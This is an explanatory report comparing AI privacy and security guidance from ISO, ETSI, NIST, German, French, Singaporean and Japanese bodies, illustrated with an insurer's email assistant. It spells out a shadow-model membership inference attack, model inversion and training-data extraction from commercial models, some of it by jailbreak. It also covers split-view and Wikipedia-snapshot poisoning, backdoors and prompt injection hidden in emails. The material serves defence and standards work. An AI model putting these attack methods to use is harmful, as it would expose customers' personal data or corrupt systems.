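Work on ISO/IEC 27091 began in February 2023. National bodies had until 25 February 2026 to comment on the draft listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025). According to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*, the final draft was registered for formal approval on 13 July 2026. There was no sign of a published standard by early December.

ISO/IEC 27091 is guidance, like ISO/IEC 27090, and ISO intends it for organisations of every size that develop or use AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, a commentary on IsecT's website, describes three main clauses. Clause 5 sets out a method for privacy analysis, in which an organisation identifies its privacy risks, analyses and evaluates them, and decides how to treat them. For example, an insurer planning to train a model on old claims would first notice that the claims contain medical details. It would then estimate how easily an outsider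 could recover those details and how much that would harm the customer. Finally, it might remove the details, restrict access to the model or drop the plan.

Clause 6 covers threats to models, including membership inference, extraction of training data, model inversion, poisoning and insiders. Clause 7 covers privacy engineering throughout the life cycle, and an annex provides a template for describing a use case.

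Clause 6 contains generic controls, which limit access, filter inputs and outputs, and anonymise data or replace names with pseudonyms. People may still be identifiable after their names are replaced. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching gender, postcode and date of birth with the public voter register. A neighbour could just as easily recognise an insurance claim about a burst pipe in a named street on a known date.

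ISO27001security finds the draft rather academic. Its most serious complaint is that the draft does not adequately address what happens when people withdraw consent to the use of their data in training and insist on deletion or correction. It also wanted more on criminals' use of AI, as it did with ISO/IEC 27090. The complaint about consent is harder to dismiss, because European law gives people a right to have their data erased and engineers need to know how to comply. However, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025) says these views came from a "brief skim-reading" of the draft, and the committee may have changed the text since.

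### Membership inference, step by step

Suppose an investigator has a copy of a man's medical letter about a back injury and wants to know whether he sent it to a particular insurer. If the letter was in the training data for that insurer's model, he probably made a claim.

The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the letter, word by word. Engineers call the prediction error the loss, and it tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. But a letter full of stock phrases has a low loss in any model, so the investigator needs something to compare it with.

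ETSI (2024), in a Technical Report on privacy numbered TR 104 225, describes the usual solution, which is to train imitations of the target, known as shadow models, on data the attacker controls. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) turned the comparison into a likelihood ratio in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. For the letter, it works as follows:

1. The investigator collects text similar to the insurer's claims and trains, say, 100 shadow models. Half of them have the letter in their training data and half do not.
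2. The investigator measures the loss of every shadow model on the letter. This gives two groups of numbers, and the investigator fits a bell curve to each.
3. The investigator measures the insurer's model on the same letter.
4. The investigator divides the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve:

   Λ = p(loss | trained with the letter) / p(loss | trained without it)

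5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the investigator concludes that the letter was in the training data.

Suppose the shadow models trained with the letter have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those trained without it average 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the insurer's model has a loss of 1.9, Λ is about 14, which means that this loss is about 14 times as likely if the model was trained on the letter as if it was not. For a letter made of stock phrases, the two loss distributions would be nearly identical and the ratio would be close to 1, however low the loss.

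The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between the true positive rate, which is the share of real members that the attack finds, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Researchers now report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. For example, suppose two attacks are tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, and both are right 52.5% of the time. The first is barely better than guessing on every record. The second identifies a tenth of the members with certainty, or 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 claims, and guesses at random on the remaining records.

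A low false positive rate also matters when most candidates are not in the training data. If an attacker tests a million letters, of which 10,000 are in the training data, an attack with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 9,900 letters as members. Even if it also found every member, almost half of the letters it flagged would be non-members. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 990.

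### How well the attack works on language models

For years, researchers did not know whether membership inference failed on large language models because the attacks were weak or because the models leaked little. Training even one shadow model of that size takes a lot of compute, so most researchers used attacks that did not need shadow models.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.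 For many individual texts, the attack's result changed so often when the researchers repeated training with different random choices that it was no better than a coin toss.

This is fairly reassuring for the company that trained the original model, because the model saw most of its vast training text only once. It is less reassuring for the insurer, whose model may see each of the 10,000 claims several times during fine-tuning, since repetition makes a record easier to detect. But fine-tuning takes little enough computation that the insurer could train the shadow models itself and run the attack before customers are exposed to it.

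### Model inversion and memorised text

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a record, rather than starting with it as in membership inference. With a face-recognition system, for example, the attacker can start from a random image, alter it repeatedly, and keep the changes that raise the system's confidence that it shows a particular person. The result may be a meaningless pattern that scores well. ETSI describes how the attacker can address this by using a second model, trained to generate likely inputs, to limit the search to realistic faces.

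Even then, the picture may be a typical face for that label rather than any photograph in the training set. ETSI also describes property inference, which could let a competitor learn what kinds of customers the insurer has without identifying any of them.

Language models can also repeat their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave each model a 50-token passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

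Companies that sell access to a model usually add filters and train it to refuse such requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They asked each model to continue the opening of a book, then kept asking for more. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered almost word for word. Newer models have replaced all four.

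| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0%, after which it refused to continue |

A famous novel is close to the worst case because its text appears on the web many times. A medical letter that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced in full. The greater concern for the insurer is text that recurs across its files, such as the name, address and policy number of a customer who wrote forty emails about one claim. Removing duplicates before training is an easy precaution, but removing only exact copies would leave in forty different emails with the same signature.

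### What differential privacy guarantees

Some defences make privacy attacks harder without ruling them out. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training, which reduces memorisation. ETSI reports that such methods often give very limited protection. Encryption can hide the training data from the company that trains the model, but it gives no guarantee about what the finished model reveals.

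Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, attributes its strength to the fact that it holds whatever else the attacker knows. The idea dates from 2006. Let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

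Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with the datasets swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means that the finished model would be almost equally likely with or without the person's data. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that promise fails.

This limits every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the person's data was in the training set, the probability of landing in *S* is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Therefore:

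true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. An attacker who wrongly identifies one non-member in a thousand as a member can expect to find at most 27 of the insurer's 10,000 claims. The next table gives the limit for other values of ε, with the same δ.

| ε | Most members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Most members found at 0.01% |
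|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.012% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.028% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.075% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 30% |

With ε = 8, the formula gives 298% at the higher false positive rate, which is above 100% and so sets no limit on an attack's success. The model may still resist real attacks, since the formula describes the worst case, but the insurer would have to show that by testing.

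ETSI overstates the guarantee when it describes a person's risk as "the same" whether or not a system uses their data. The two risks are only close, and ε determines how close. The guarantee also does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from general patterns. If the model learns that roofers often injure their backs, anyone can apply that pattern to a particular roofer, including one who has never made a claim.

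### What it costs

Training a model with differential privacy usually changes one step of ordinary training. The software computes how each example would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size so that no single example has much influence, and adds random noise to the total. More noise gives a smaller ε and a less accurate model.

Google (2025) used differential privacy from the start to train *VaultGemma*, a language model with 1 billion parameters. The guarantee was strong, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. When Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from its training documents, it detected no memorisation. But this protection made the model less useful, and Google judged it to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few companies would accept that for a general chatbot, though it might be enough for sorting claims by type.

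*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson et al., 2014) showed that an attacker could use a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to help infer a patient's genetic markers. Differential privacy strong enough to prevent this made the recommended doses so much less accurate that, in simulated trials, more patients had strokes, bled or died.

Public data can reduce the drawbacks of protecting privacy. In one method that ETSI describes, the developer splits the sensitive data into separate parts and trains a classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on labels for a set of public examples, with some noise added to the votes, and the developer trains the final model on the labelled examples. The method suits a system that sorts claims into categories. It helps less where no similar public data exists, as is often true of medical records.

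### Judging a vendor's claim

A supplier may tell the insurer that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on how to judge such claims. NIST issued a draft in December 2023 and made the wording more precise in the final version.

The first thing to ask for is ε. According to the NIST draft (2023), the consensus was that a value of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems used values up to 20, but experiments had shown that values near 20 do not always protect people. How to choose ε was still an open research question.

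The insurer should also ask for δ. NIST describes 0.00001 as a reasonable choice in most cases when comparing guarantees, but the right value depends on the number of people in the data. In a dataset of a million people, a method that picked one person at random and published their whole record would satisfy the definition with that δ, because each person's chance of exposure is one in a million.

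NIST considers the unit of privacy in many ways at least as important as the privacy parameter ε. A guarantee may cover a single record or everything a person contributed. If it covers one email, an attacker might not be able to tell whether that email was in the training data, but could still work out that its sender wrote forty times about a back injury. NIST recommends covering everything a person contributed by default. The guarantee in *VaultGemma* covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many passages has less protection than its ε suggests.

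Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. The total privacy loss from separate analyses of the same data is at most the sum of their ε values. If the insurer trained a new model on the same claims every month, each with ε = 1, that limit would reach 12 after a year, although more careful accounting can often give a lower figure.

The differential privacy guarantee also depends on ordinary security. If a thief copies the original claims from a shared folder, the noise in the model does not protect the people in them. NIST therefore pictures the guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top and access control, trust in the people who handle the data, and data collection at the base. NIST has called differential privacy the best method it knows of against attacks on a trained model, but warns that it will not prevent every kind.

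The guidance does not set a pass mark. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", and that small groups need more noise because they stand out. This advice is reasonable for an expert, but a buyer without one could at least reject any supplier that cannot give its ε, δ and unit of privacy.

### What EN 304 223 requires

The European Standard uses none of these measures. Threat modelling *should* address model inversion and membership inference (5.1.3-1), and Developers *should* evaluate outputs to ensure that nobody can reverse engineer the training data or non-public aspects of the model (5.2.5-4). ETSI doesn't specify which attack to test, a false positive rate or an acceptable result. Since both provisions are recommendations, the insurer could skip the privacy tests and still conform. If it did run them, it could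 use the easiest attack to run, report that average accuracy was little better than guessing, and miss the tenth of its customers that a better attack would expose.

ETSI could require Developers who train on personal data to report the true positive rate of a membership inference attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%, along with the attack and the number of shadow models they used. An insurer could then compare two suppliers, and each Data Custodian could still decide what rate was acceptable. A single threshold for everyone would be hard to justify, because revealing that someone's record was in the training data is harmful if the dataset covers HIV patients but harmless if it contains film reviews.

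In May 2025 Cadzow listed a proposed ETSI specification, TS 104 225, that would extend the 2024 report on privacy and turn it into requirements. It was meant to cover the right to be forgotten and to ensure that nobody could recover data after its removal from an AI system. There has been no sign of a published version. The 2024 report would give the drafters little guidance on removal, because its passage on deletion concerns stored data and backup copies and does not explain how to remove anything from a trained model.

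### Removing a person from a trained model

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. An insurer can quickly delete a customer's claim from its files. Removing the claim from a model trained on it is harder because the model holds no separate record of the person to delete, as Kolpakov explains in *The AI right to unlearn*.

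As with poisoned data, the most reliable method is to retrain the model without the records. The insurer could do this every month for its fine-tuned model, leaving out everyone who had asked for deletion. The company that built the original model can't reasonably repeat months of training to remove one person's name that appeared on a web page.

Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The adjustment is often superficial. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) stored the weights of models that had undergone unlearning with less precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression,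 and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change. A rule like the one ETSI proposed, that nobody can recover the data, would have to cover later compression or retraining of the model.

It would also need a test, and membership inference offers one, since a model that has unlearned a letter should respond to it as the shadow models that were never trained on it do. This could work for a large batch of deleted records, but Hayes and colleagues found the verdicts unstable, which makes them weak evidence for any one person. A customer who asks for proof that the model has unlearned a particular letter may not be able to get it.

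Differential privacy could make deletion less urgent. If ε is small and the guarantee covers everything the customer contributed, the model is already close to one trained without that customer. Whether a regulator would accept this as erasure is a separate legal question. The argument also weakens as more customers request deletion.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises organisations to keep personal data out of training sets where possible, record the sources they use, and be open about the limits on erasure. The insurer can easily follow the first recommendation by fine-tuning the model on invented claims that show the right tone and leaving the real ones in the policy database, which the assistant already searches for each email. If a customer asked for deletion, an employee could delete the record from the database, and the assistant could no longer retrieve it.

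## Guidance from United States, German and French agencies

An insurer that keeps its claims in a database has to control what its AI assistant can read there, even if it never trains a model on them. EN 304 223 covers this in a single provision on permissions. Agencies in the United States, Germany and France specify the same protection as a numbered control, an outcome to reach or advice in prose. None of their documents binds a private insurer, but an engineer can act on some of them much sooner than on others.

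### A numbered control, adapted to AI

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems. Each control has a number, a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Some also have blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in.

Least privilege is control AC-06. *Access Control*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills in the blanks in several of the control's extensions. One extension stops chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it, and FedRAMP applies this to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it would suit the insurer's assistant, which could then open only the policies that the support worker using it can open.

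An overlay adjusts the catalogue for a particular use. NIST proposed a series of AI overlays in August 2025 and released an outline of the first, for predictive AI, in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The table compares the outline's treatment of AC-06 with the general text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue.

| | General wording | AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Allow only the access needed for assigned tasks | Unchanged |
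| Who it covers | Users, and processes acting for them | People, services, models, training pipelines and AI agents |
| Accounts | Consider extra roles and accounts where necessary | Consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs a model |
| Limits | Privileges no higher than the work needs | Access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources |
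| Changes over time | Not specific to AI | Expect access needs to change during the life cycle |

The outline covers 11 controls in this way. NIST leaves each control's requirement unchanged but extends the discussion, and it suggests how to fill in one blank, the frequency of vulnerability scans. Organisations would scan when they deploy a system, after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals they choose. "Significant" is about as vague as the "major" update in EN 304 223.

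The longer discussions are still useful because an engineer who reads only the general wording might run a whole AI project from one shared account. With separate accounts, an intruder who takes over the monitoring tool cannot use it to change the training data.

NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as security software looks for SQL injection. This may work for a model that reads sensor measurements, but it will be hard to apply to language models. The insurer's assistant, for example, reads ordinary emails, and "please send me the details of policy 4471" could be an attack or a customer's honest request.

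NIST lists another 48 controls that it might include, from output filtering and differential privacy to automatic voltage controls. It assumes that the organisation has already implemented the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Many federal contractors will have done so, but a firm of ten people almost certainly hasn't, so the overlay would build on controls that the firm lacks. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption.

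The work is behind schedule. NIST planned full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and all five final volumes in 2027, if it had the resources. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the newest text. The insurer needs the volume on generative AI, and NIST has not listed a draft of it. The project's name changed in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone searching for the overlays now needs to use both COSIS and the old name, COSAiS.

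### An outcome to reach

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve, grouped into functions such as Protect and Detect, and then into categories and subcategories. Least privilege is part of subcategory PR.AA-05, under which an organisation sets access permissions in a policy, enforces them and reviews them. Each organisation chooses how to achieve these results.

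*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations for AI to these outcomes. NIST published the preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. Its three focus areas are protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI for defence (Defend) and stopping attacks that use AI (Thwart). Only Secure is about AI security as EN 304 223 uses the term.

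A security manager could use PR.AA-05 to check whether the insurer's access policy mentions the assistant and who reviews its permissions. If the insurer already reports to its board under the framework, it can include AI in the same report. The framework is much less useful to an engineer configuring the database account, because its outcomes do not specify which tables the account should be able to read.

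The draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may come to use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence. That could happen with a final version, but judging a company against a preliminary draft would be unfair.

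### Advice on data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and owners of national security systems to review the guidance.

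NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) sets out ten practices. The one closest to least privilege is to sort data by sensitivity and control access accordingly. The agencies add that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so the insurer should protect a draft reply as carefully as the medical letter it summarises.

The most practical advice is on provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model on invented claims. It would proceed roughly like this:

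1. An employee checks the dataset and signs it digitally. The signature is tied to the exact contents, so any later change makes it invalid.
2. Anyone who revises the data signs the new version, and the insurer stores it as a new entry without overwriting the old one.
3. A signed ledger records each change. People can add entries to it but cannot alter earlier ones.
4. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the insurer stops the run and audits the data.

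This addresses part of the insider problem that IsecT raised about ISO/IEC 27090. An employee who adds poisoned examples either signs them or leaves an unsigned change. But a signature only identifies who made a change, so somebody still has to notice that the change was harmful.

Data from the web is harder to protect. Many large image datasets are lists of links, and some of the linked domains expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures, so that later users download something the curator never saw. The agencies call this split-view poisoning. They report that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. An inexpensive remedy is for the curator to publish a hash of each item and for users to discard any download that does not match.

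An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, leaving editors no time to undo the change. The agencies advise Wikipedia and similar sites to randomise the order in which they copy pages, or to freeze edits long enough for a review. Data collected from the open web has no trusted original to hash, so a developer could instead accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. Organisations that lack the resources for such checks should not use this data, at least for now.

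Later research has weakened the agencies' recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Extra clean text did not stop the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. The advice may still help against attacks like the one Draganov and colleagues studied, which depended on the share of the data that was poisoned.

The guidance also covers data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but it does not reliably identify the cause. A storm could triple the number of roof claims overnight, and a switch from miles to kilometres, one of the agencies' own examples of drift, would also be sudden. An attack may also cause no change at first, because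 a backdoor has no effect until someone uses its trigger.

The insurer never sees the original model's training data and can do little about it. The agencies recommend asking the developer to certify that the model contains no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this even if the model had an undiscovered backdoor.

### An architecture that does not trust the model

In a zero trust system, no component is trusted by default, even inside the organisation's own network. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, applied this idea to language models in a joint paper, which ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates to 11 August 2025. It is for system architects, operators and public authorities. Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* records it as non-mandatory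 and lists its six principles. In the insurer's assistant, they might work as follows:

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** A support worker logs in and opens an email. The database gives the assistant access to that customer's policy only, whatever the model asks for.
2. **Input and output restrictions.** One filter checks the email before the model reads it. Another checks the draft, and blocks any policy number that does not belong to the sender.
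3. **Sandboxing.** The model runs in an isolated environment without open internet access, and starts afresh with each email, so hidden instructions in one cannot affect the next.
4. **Monitoring, reporting and controlling.** The insurer watches for unusual requests and can shut the assistant down.
5. **Threat intelligence.** Its engineers follow reports of new attacks and update the filters.
6. **Awareness.** Staff learn why they should not trust a draft merely because it reads well.

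The first and third do most of the work because, unlike a filter, they do not depend on how an email is worded.

Kühn (2025), a BSI official, said in a presentation that the paper gives risk scenarios and specific countermeasures for each principle. He also reported its warnings that blindly trusting a model's output is dangerous and that full autonomy without human oversight is inadvisable. ANSSI's summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), recommends human supervision of critical decisions. The paper does not prescribe particular technologies, so two architects could follow it and build quite different systems.

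The BSI has also written a guide to countering "evasion attacks" on language models, for developers and IT managers who run a pre-trained model. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes these attacks as hiding instructions in websites, emails or code. NIST and ETSI would call this indirect prompt injection, so the BSI's term may confuse readers of NIST's taxonomy. The BSI accepts that no single measure stops these attacks.

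ANSSI's other main document, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), is a high-level risk analysis for people deciding whether and where to use AI. The agency published it for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with co-signatories including Germany, the UK, Canada and Singapore. It builds on the 2023 joint guidelines and has checklists in an annex. Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* highlights its advice to assess risks, map the supply chain and monitor systems continuously. For the insurer, mapping the supply chain would mean listing the model company, the cloud provider and anyone else whose failure could expose a customer's policy.

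### What an engineer can do tomorrow

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Written for | A task for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI overlays | Outline of one volume | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 | Give each AI service its own account |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Organisations that manage cyber risk | Check that the access policy covers AI |
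| Joint guidance on data security | Published May 2025 | Organisations that use AI | Hash and sign the datasets |
| BSI and ANSSI's zero trust principles | Published August 2025 | Architects, operators and authorities | List what the system could do if the model turned hostile |
| ANSSI's risk analysis | Published February 2025 | Organisations adopting AI | Work through the checklists |

Engineers preparing training data would get the most from the joint guidance, and those designing assistants from the zero trust principles. Auditors could eventually get the most from the overlays, because they can ask for evidence on a specific control by its number, such as AC-06.

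There is little evidence that organisations have used any of these documents to secure an AI system. The clearest case concerns an earlier ANSSI guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024). A working group at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, wrote its own guide to turn ANSSI's principles into specific actions and methods. Practitioners therefore took the advice seriously, but evidently needed another document to apply it. SP 800-53 itself is heavily used, as FedRAMP's settings for cloud providers show, but this does not show that organisations use the AI overlays.

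### Extend the catalogue or write something new

The main argument for extending a catalogue is that security teams already know the controls and auditors know how to check them. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, workshop feedback led the agency to plan practical guidelines based on existing frameworks, which techUK also wanted from the British government. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, 2025) offers some technical support, presenting a design based on established principles that greatly reduced privacy risks in tests while the agents remained useful.

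But a catalogue that covers every kind of computer system has to be general, and some attacks on AI depend on details. Provenance is one of the controls NIST may add to its overlay. An engineer could keep perfect records under that control and still download pictures from an expired domain, because the word "provenance" doesn't suggest checking who owns the website today. The joint guidance describes the attack, its cost and the hash check that stops it. The agencies could also publish this advice without first fitting it into a catalogue, while users of NIST's overlays are still waiting for a full draft.

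In *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, ANSSI supports both applying existing cybersecurity rules and writing new ones for the peculiarities of AI. This seems right, provided that the new documents cover only what is new. Access rights, logs and supplier checks fit easily into a catalogue that companies already use, and a separate AI version would mostly duplicate paperwork. Poisoned data and models that follow instructions in strangers' emails need their own guidance, which its writers must be able to revise when a study like Souly's overturns it.

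## National guidance in Asia-Pacific: Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India

Australia follows NIST's approach by adding AI controls to a manual that security teams already use. Singapore, Japan and South Korea have written separate guidance on AI security, and India has extended its guidelines on software inventories. Government bodies from all of these countries except India co-published the 2023 guidelines for secure AI development with the NCSC and CISA, so those four started from much of the same advice.

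Suppose a software supplier wants to sell the insurer's assistant as a product to insurers and public bodies in all five countries. None of the guidance is law, but some of it will affect whether customers buy it.

### Singapore: fourteen principles and a menu of controls

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published two documents on 15 October 2024. CSA's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) contains principles for "system owners", meaning organisations that adopt AI systems, and the Companion Guide contains practical controls. CSA wrote the Companion Guide with AI and cybersecurity practitioners, drawing on OWASP's lists of top risks and on MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI (CSA, *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, 2024).

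The 14 principles follow five stages, which are close to ETSI's phases.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Train staff; assess risks |
| Development | Secure the supply chain; consider security when choosing a model; track and protect assets; secure the development environment |
| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure; prepare for incidents; test before release |
| Operations and maintenance | Monitor inputs; monitor outputs and behaviour; manage the risks of updates; let people report vulnerabilities |
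| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

Singapore had a principle on disposal three months before the UK added one to its code. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites both Singapore documents, so British officials knew of them, but this does not prove that the UK copied the principle.

CSA covers ordinary threats such as supply chain attacks, intrusion and denial of service (overloading a system so that nobody can use it). It also covers data poisoning, evasion, inference and extraction, and refers readers to NIST's taxonomy for details. Like the UK, it leaves out AI safety and criminals' use of AI.

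An owner assesses the risks to its system, then ranks them by severity, impact and the resources available. It chooses controls for the most important risks and decides whether to accept the remaining ones. CSA suggests repeating the assessment more often than for conventional software, because AI systems learn their behaviour from data. The main difference from ETSI's baseline is that CSA sets no minimum set of controls, so an owner that ranked its risks badly could adopt only a few controls and still have followed the method.

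Loh Chee Keong, a consultant at CSA, showed how the controls work at a meeting of Singapore's association of information security professionals. His slides, in AiSP's *AI SIG Meetup* (2025), give the number of controls as 51 and apply several of them to a chatbot that looks up information from official websites before it answers. For the insurer's assistant, the control on monitoring inputs would work like this:

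1. Principle 4.1 suggests that owners monitor and log queries. CSA warns that an outside provider may not do so, for privacy reasons, so the insurer should not assume that the model company keeps a record.
2. Control 4.1.1 in the Companion Guide is more specific. The insurer monitors inputs for possible attacks and suspicious activity.
3. In Loh's example, the owner puts a gateway in front of the model, which detects and filters prompt injection. The insurer's gateway would check each customer email.
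4. The insurer marks the control "Yes", "No" or "NA" in a checklist and describes what it did.
5. Control 4.2.2, on human oversight, deals with attacks that get past the filter. A system manager regularly reads the logs, looking for strange answers.

This is better advice than ETSI's, which requires logs to be kept but not reviewed. But a "Yes" in the checklist shows only that the insurer has a filter, not what share of hostile emails it would stop. The log review may also find a successful attack only days after a customer's details have been sent to a stranger.

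For the control "Consider model hardening", the same checklist gives the example of a system prompt that sets boundaries for the chatbot's answers. This is a weaker example, because a system prompt leaves the model unchanged and prompt injection can override it. Later at the same meeting, Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads OWASP's Singapore chapter, advised that nobody should use a system prompt as a security control. Wong's advice is safer, so the supplier should write a careful system prompt but not count it as hardening.

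Both documents are voluntary, though CSA "strongly" encourages owners to consider the principles. CSA promised to keep them up to date and has since written an addendum on AI agents. Loh also described plans to contribute to standards and adapt the controls to higher-risk sectors. The British citation is a sign of influence, but there is little evidence on how many companies in Singapore use the controls.

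### Japan: two attacks and a division of labour

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its guideline on technical measures for AI security, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), in March 2026. An expert subcommittee had worked on the subject since September 2025, and the ministry consulted on a draft from 26 December to 29 January. The published materials are in Japanese only, according to the ministry's *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026).

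The guideline is for AI developers and AI providers, and its scope is much narrower than Singapore's. The draft gave measures against two attacks, prompt injection and denial of service. The ministry considered these relatively likely because an attacker can carry them out largely by entering prompts. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, asked for a clearer explanation of this choice. It pointed out that Japan's AI Safety Institute had published a comprehensive survey of known attacks in March 2025.

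The ministry's choice is reasonable for a company that deploys somebody else's model unchanged, but a company that fine-tunes a model also needs advice on poisoning and would have to look elsewhere. The subcommittee's report, *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025), was broader. It classified attacks on image AI and included an appendix on documents from NIST, OWASP and the NCSC. The appendix is the clearest sign of what Japan took from abroad.

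Japan's most useful addition is to divide the work between the two roles. In the annex, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the measures for language models include the following:

| Role | Measure | For the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Train the model to resist improper instructions | The model company trains it on examples of hostile text |
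| AI provider | Strengthen resistance through the system prompt | The supplier tells the model to treat emails as information and not as orders |
| AI provider | Check inputs, outputs and outside data with guardrails | A filter checks the email, the policy record and the draft |

The supplier in this example is an AI provider, so it is responsible for two of these tasks. Japan uses the system prompt as one of three layers of defence. This is sounder than Singapore's example because a filter outside the model may still catch an attack that the prompt failed to stop. The supplier would still need to limit what the assistant can open, in case all three layers fail.

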